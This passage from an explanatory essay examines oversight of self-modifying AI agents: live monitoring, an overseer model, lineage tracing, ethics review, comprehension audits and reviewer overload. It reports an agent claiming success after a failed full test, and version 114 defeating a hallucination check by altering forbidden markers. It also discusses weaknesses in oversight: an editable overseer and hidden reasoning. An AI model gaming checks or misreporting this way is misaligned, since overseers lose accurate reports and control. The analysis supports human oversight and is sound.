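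A web page displays every event as it happens, including the model's written reasoning, tool use and calls to sub-agents, which handle parts of the job. The paper includes a condensed record of one typical self-edit, which took just over ten minutes and contained 38 tool calls and 49 messages, or about one event every seven seconds. At that pace, a person could follow the general course of the edit but could hardly evaluate each step.

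Even an outline can be useful. In this record, a command that apparently tested the whole agent failed after two minutes. The agent then tested only the new component, which passed, and reported success. Someone who read only its closing summary might not learn that the larger test had failed.

A second model, the overseer, also monitors the run. Every 30 seconds it receives a shortened record of events and checks whether an agent is stuck, repeating itself or straying from its task. It can message the agent or, in serious cases, cancel its work, but its instructions are to warn first and cancel sparingly. As configured, it mostly keeps the agent productive, although Robeyns and colleagues note that users could also instruct it to cancel an agent for unsafe behavior.

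A more basic weakness is that the overseer was part of the code the agent could edit. None of the edits listed in the paper changes it. But the selection rule rewards speed and low cost, so if the overseer's calls count towards the total time and cost, a version that called it less often would have a slight advantage. Keeping the overseer outside the editable code, as Ganesan did with the Infinity Machine's scorers, would prevent this.

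Robeyns and colleagues consider the display and the overseer a strong safeguard while the weights stay frozen, because it would then be difficult, though not impossible, for the model to hide messages in its written reasoning. They write that observation alone would be "clearly inadequate" if the system also updated its weights. That seems right, because reading a model's reasoning helps only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and further training could weaken that connection without this showing on the display.

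### Tracing a fault through the lineage

A complete lineage lets people find the edit that introduced a fault, even if everyone missed it at the time. They test a version from the middle of the chain. If it has the fault, they search the earlier half, and otherwise the later half. This takes at most three tests for the six edits that led to the best SWE-bench agent, and at most ten for a chain of 1,000. It works only if the fault stays once it appears and the test reliably reveals it. If the fault shows up only occasionally, people have to run the test many times at each step.

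Once reviewers have found a faulty edit, they can go back to the version before it, losing everything built since, or remove the faulty lines from the latest version and test it again. The archive also shows which other versions need checking. In the SWE-bench run, many later versions descended from version 24, which introduced the exact-text replacement command, so a fault in that edit could have reached all of them.

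A bad change can be hard to recognize, as the edit behind version 114 shows. That version got its perfect score by defeating the hallucination check. The agent replaced the markers that recorded tool use, and its comment in the code described the change as a switch to a structured format. On its own, the edit looks like ordinary tidying. It defeated the check because the checking program, in a separate file that the agent couldn't see, was still searching for the old markers. To catch the problem, a reviewer had to know how the check worked or remember that the agent's instructions forbade changing the markers.

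A lineage also doesn't show why a version behaves as it does. It records what changed in the program, but the behavior depends on how the underlying model responds to the change. Zhang and colleagues note that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another, and nobody can see that by reading the tool's code.

Researchers can remove edits and retest the agent to see which ones affected its performance, but the edits may interact, so researchers may need to test combinations of them. The best agent's six edits have $2^6 = 64$ possible combinations. Testing each combination on 60 tasks would cost about $350, so testing them all would cost about $22,400, roughly as much as the whole experiment. Some combinations wouldn't run, because later edits build on earlier ones.

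### Review before the experiment

People can also review an experiment before it starts. According to the ethics statement in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, the work did not need approval from an institutional review board because it involved no human subjects or personal data. This is a fair reading of the boards' role, which is to protect people who take part in research. But the exemption therefore did not depend on whether self-modification was safe, and the people at risk from an escaped or faulty agent would be outside the experiment.

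Conference rules leave a similar gap. The code of ethics of NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, does not mention systems that modify themselves. Its section on harms caused by the research process covers participants and data, and NeurIPS tells authors to follow their institution's review process if their research involves human participants. In another section, NeurIPS asks authors to consider how people could misuse their technology and whether it could cause serious accidents in the real world. It also requires a completed checklist for every paper and reminds authors that their funders and institutions may have further requirements.

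The timing of ethics review also limits what a conference can do. NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteer ethics reviewers to assess up to five papers each in July and August, after the experiments were finished. By then, a reviewer can object to publication but can't improve the sandbox in which the experiments ran.

*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) recommends earlier review by a committee modeled mainly on institutional biosafety committees, with features borrowed from the committees that oversee research on people and animals. The level of review would depend on a project's risk.

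Biosafety is a better model than the protection of human subjects, because it deals with what an experiment could release. Its history also shows how review can become routine. When the United States introduced guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976, a national committee reviewed every proposal from individual researchers. From 1978, committees at the research institutions took over most of that work. Jordan reports that by September 2019, the National Institutes of Health had 1,362 registered biosafety committees.

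Self-modification would complicate one ordinary rule of such review. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, which sets out ethical principles for medical research, researchers may not amend a protocol without the committee's approval. If every self-edit counted as an amendment, a committee would have to meet several times a day. It could instead approve limits in advance, such as which files the agent may change, which model it runs on and what network access it has. Moving to a stronger model or allowing weight updates would then require a new application.

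Other proposals are broader. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) proposes an international body that could require approval before high-risk AI research begins. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that institutions using advanced AI systems as researchers require a safety case, independent evaluation, complete audit trails and the ability to suspend a system immediately. It also recommends giving a system more independence only after the system has proved reliable under closer supervision. Extending independence in stages could suit a long series of self-modifications better than a single approval at the start.

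### Asking people to explain what they approved

A person can approve an edit without understanding it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing whether people at the leading AI companies understand the edits they approve. They cite the Beijing red line's requirement for human approval and argue that approval without understanding is meaningless.

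Auditors would choose a "contribution", such as a completed experiment or a change to a training recipe. They would study it without telling the staff responsible, then call those staff to a meeting at short notice so that they had little time to prepare. The meeting might last 90 minutes and would resemble the oral defence of a thesis. Staff could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions for them.

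The auditors would ask what the contribution does, why its designers chose that approach, what it depends on, how it fails and how it changed during development. Staff would need to understand the design, the code and the process thoroughly, and know the results well. They wouldn't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what researchers in the field already know. No single person would have to know everything, but each important point would need at least one person who could answer questions about it.

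The result would be a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing the gaps, or a failure. After a failure, the team would have to stop developing the contribution, and the company could not release anything that depended on it, even internally, until the team demonstrated the missing understanding. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release anything and require it to withdraw affected releases. Staff could appeal, but the restrictions would normally stay in place during the appeal.

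A fictional example in the paper shows what the auditors are looking for. A team has built a program that trains many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one on for further evaluation. Coding agents wrote about 70% of the program, people reviewed every change, and all the tests passed. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program leaves unfinished runs out of the ranking. When a colleague is asked to show where this happens, they find that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished version could therefore be ranked best using a score it never earned. Nobody at the meeting knows whether this has happened, so the team fails.

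In another example, an engineer handled an odd result poorly but still passes the audit, because she can say what she did and admits what she doesn't know. The audit tests only whether people understand their work, not whether the work is good or safe.

Auditors wouldn't need to examine everything to detect a general decline. If a fraction $f$ of contributions would fail, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

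$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

A 99% chance of finding at least one failure requires 17 audits if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 audits if the rate is 5%.

Nobody has tried the method yet. Bodkin and colleagues outline a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months, which would take auditors about 1,000 hours, or about 45 hours per audit. They would test, among other things, whether two auditors grading separately agree at least 90% of the time. They also acknowledge that auditors who depend on a company for money or access have a reason to be lenient. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted could carry out the audits, but neither company has committed to testing its staff's understanding.

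### More edits than anyone can read

Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they can't check an agent's work in time.

The Darwin Gödel Machine made about 5.7 edits a day. Suppose, for illustration, that a person needs an hour to read an edit, understand it and decide whether to accept it, and works eight hours every day. The lower rows of the table show what would happen if the same process ran 10 or 100 times as fast.

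| Edits per day | Time one reviewer has for each | Reviewers needed at an hour per edit |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 | 84 minutes | 1 |
| 57 | 8 minutes | 8 |
| 570 | 50 seconds | 72 |

At ten times the original speed, a single reviewer would have eight minutes for each edit. The easiest way to keep up would be to approve whatever looked reasonable, which would probably have included version 114's tidy new record.

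Reviewers who read only a sample of the edits don't have to rush, but most edits go unread. At 57 edits a day, one reviewer could read eight properly. If 5% of edits were harmful and the reviewer always recognized them, the reviewer would have to read 45 edits to have a 90% chance of finding at least one harmful edit, which would take between five and six days. By then the system would have made about 320 edits, around 16 of them harmful. The reviewer would know that something was wrong with the process, but would still have to search the system's lineage for the other harmful edits.

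Reviewers of AI research code already show signs of being stretched. In the 2,135 open-source repositories that Bodkin and colleagues studied, regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. Among merged changes with no detectable use of AI, people still reviewed about 80%, much as before. But by June 2026, reviewers wrote fewer than half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. For changes with detectable use of AI, the rate was 36% of the early-2024 level. Fewer comments might mean cleaner code, and companies' private work may look different. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if people kept approving changes but read them less closely.

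Comprehension audits discourage teams from approving changes they don't understand, because a failed audit stops the work. The audits don't give reviewers any more time, so a team whose system produced 57 edits a day would have to hire more reviewers, slow the system down or risk failing. In effect, the audits would limit the pace of changes to what people can understand, whereas a waiting period imposes a fixed delay. This is the strongest argument for the audits, but it depends on auditors being willing to stop a company that is racing its competitors.

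The team could also understand the work at a higher level. Under the proposal, a contribution can include hundreds of agent runs, and the people who directed them answer for the whole contribution. Audits would be impractical at a large company without this allowance, but it could let auditors miss faults in the details. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper explains the outer loop and all six edits behind the best agent, so the researchers could probably pass an audit of their experiment. But a researcher could correctly explain the purpose of version 114's new record without realizing that the record had disabled a check. Auditors might discover this if they thought to ask what else used the old markers.

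Cao would judge oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognize how serious it is. Companies could measure this with drills. Bodkin and colleagues describe other researchers' proposal that a company direct an AI system to sabotage the company's research, then check whether its safeguards catch the attempt. That proposal mainly tests automated safeguards, but a company could also plant harmless faults in the edits its staff review and record how many they find and how quickly. If a team missed most of the faults, its approvals would mean little, even if every member could explain the system's design.

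Audits, like the live display, can fail to show how a system's changes to its own weights affect its behavior. The staff would have to explain the training data, the code and the test results, but under the proposal they would not have to explain why the model behaves as it does. A team could therefore pass an audit even if a weight update had made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, as long as nobody had tested for that and everyone could describe the training correctly.
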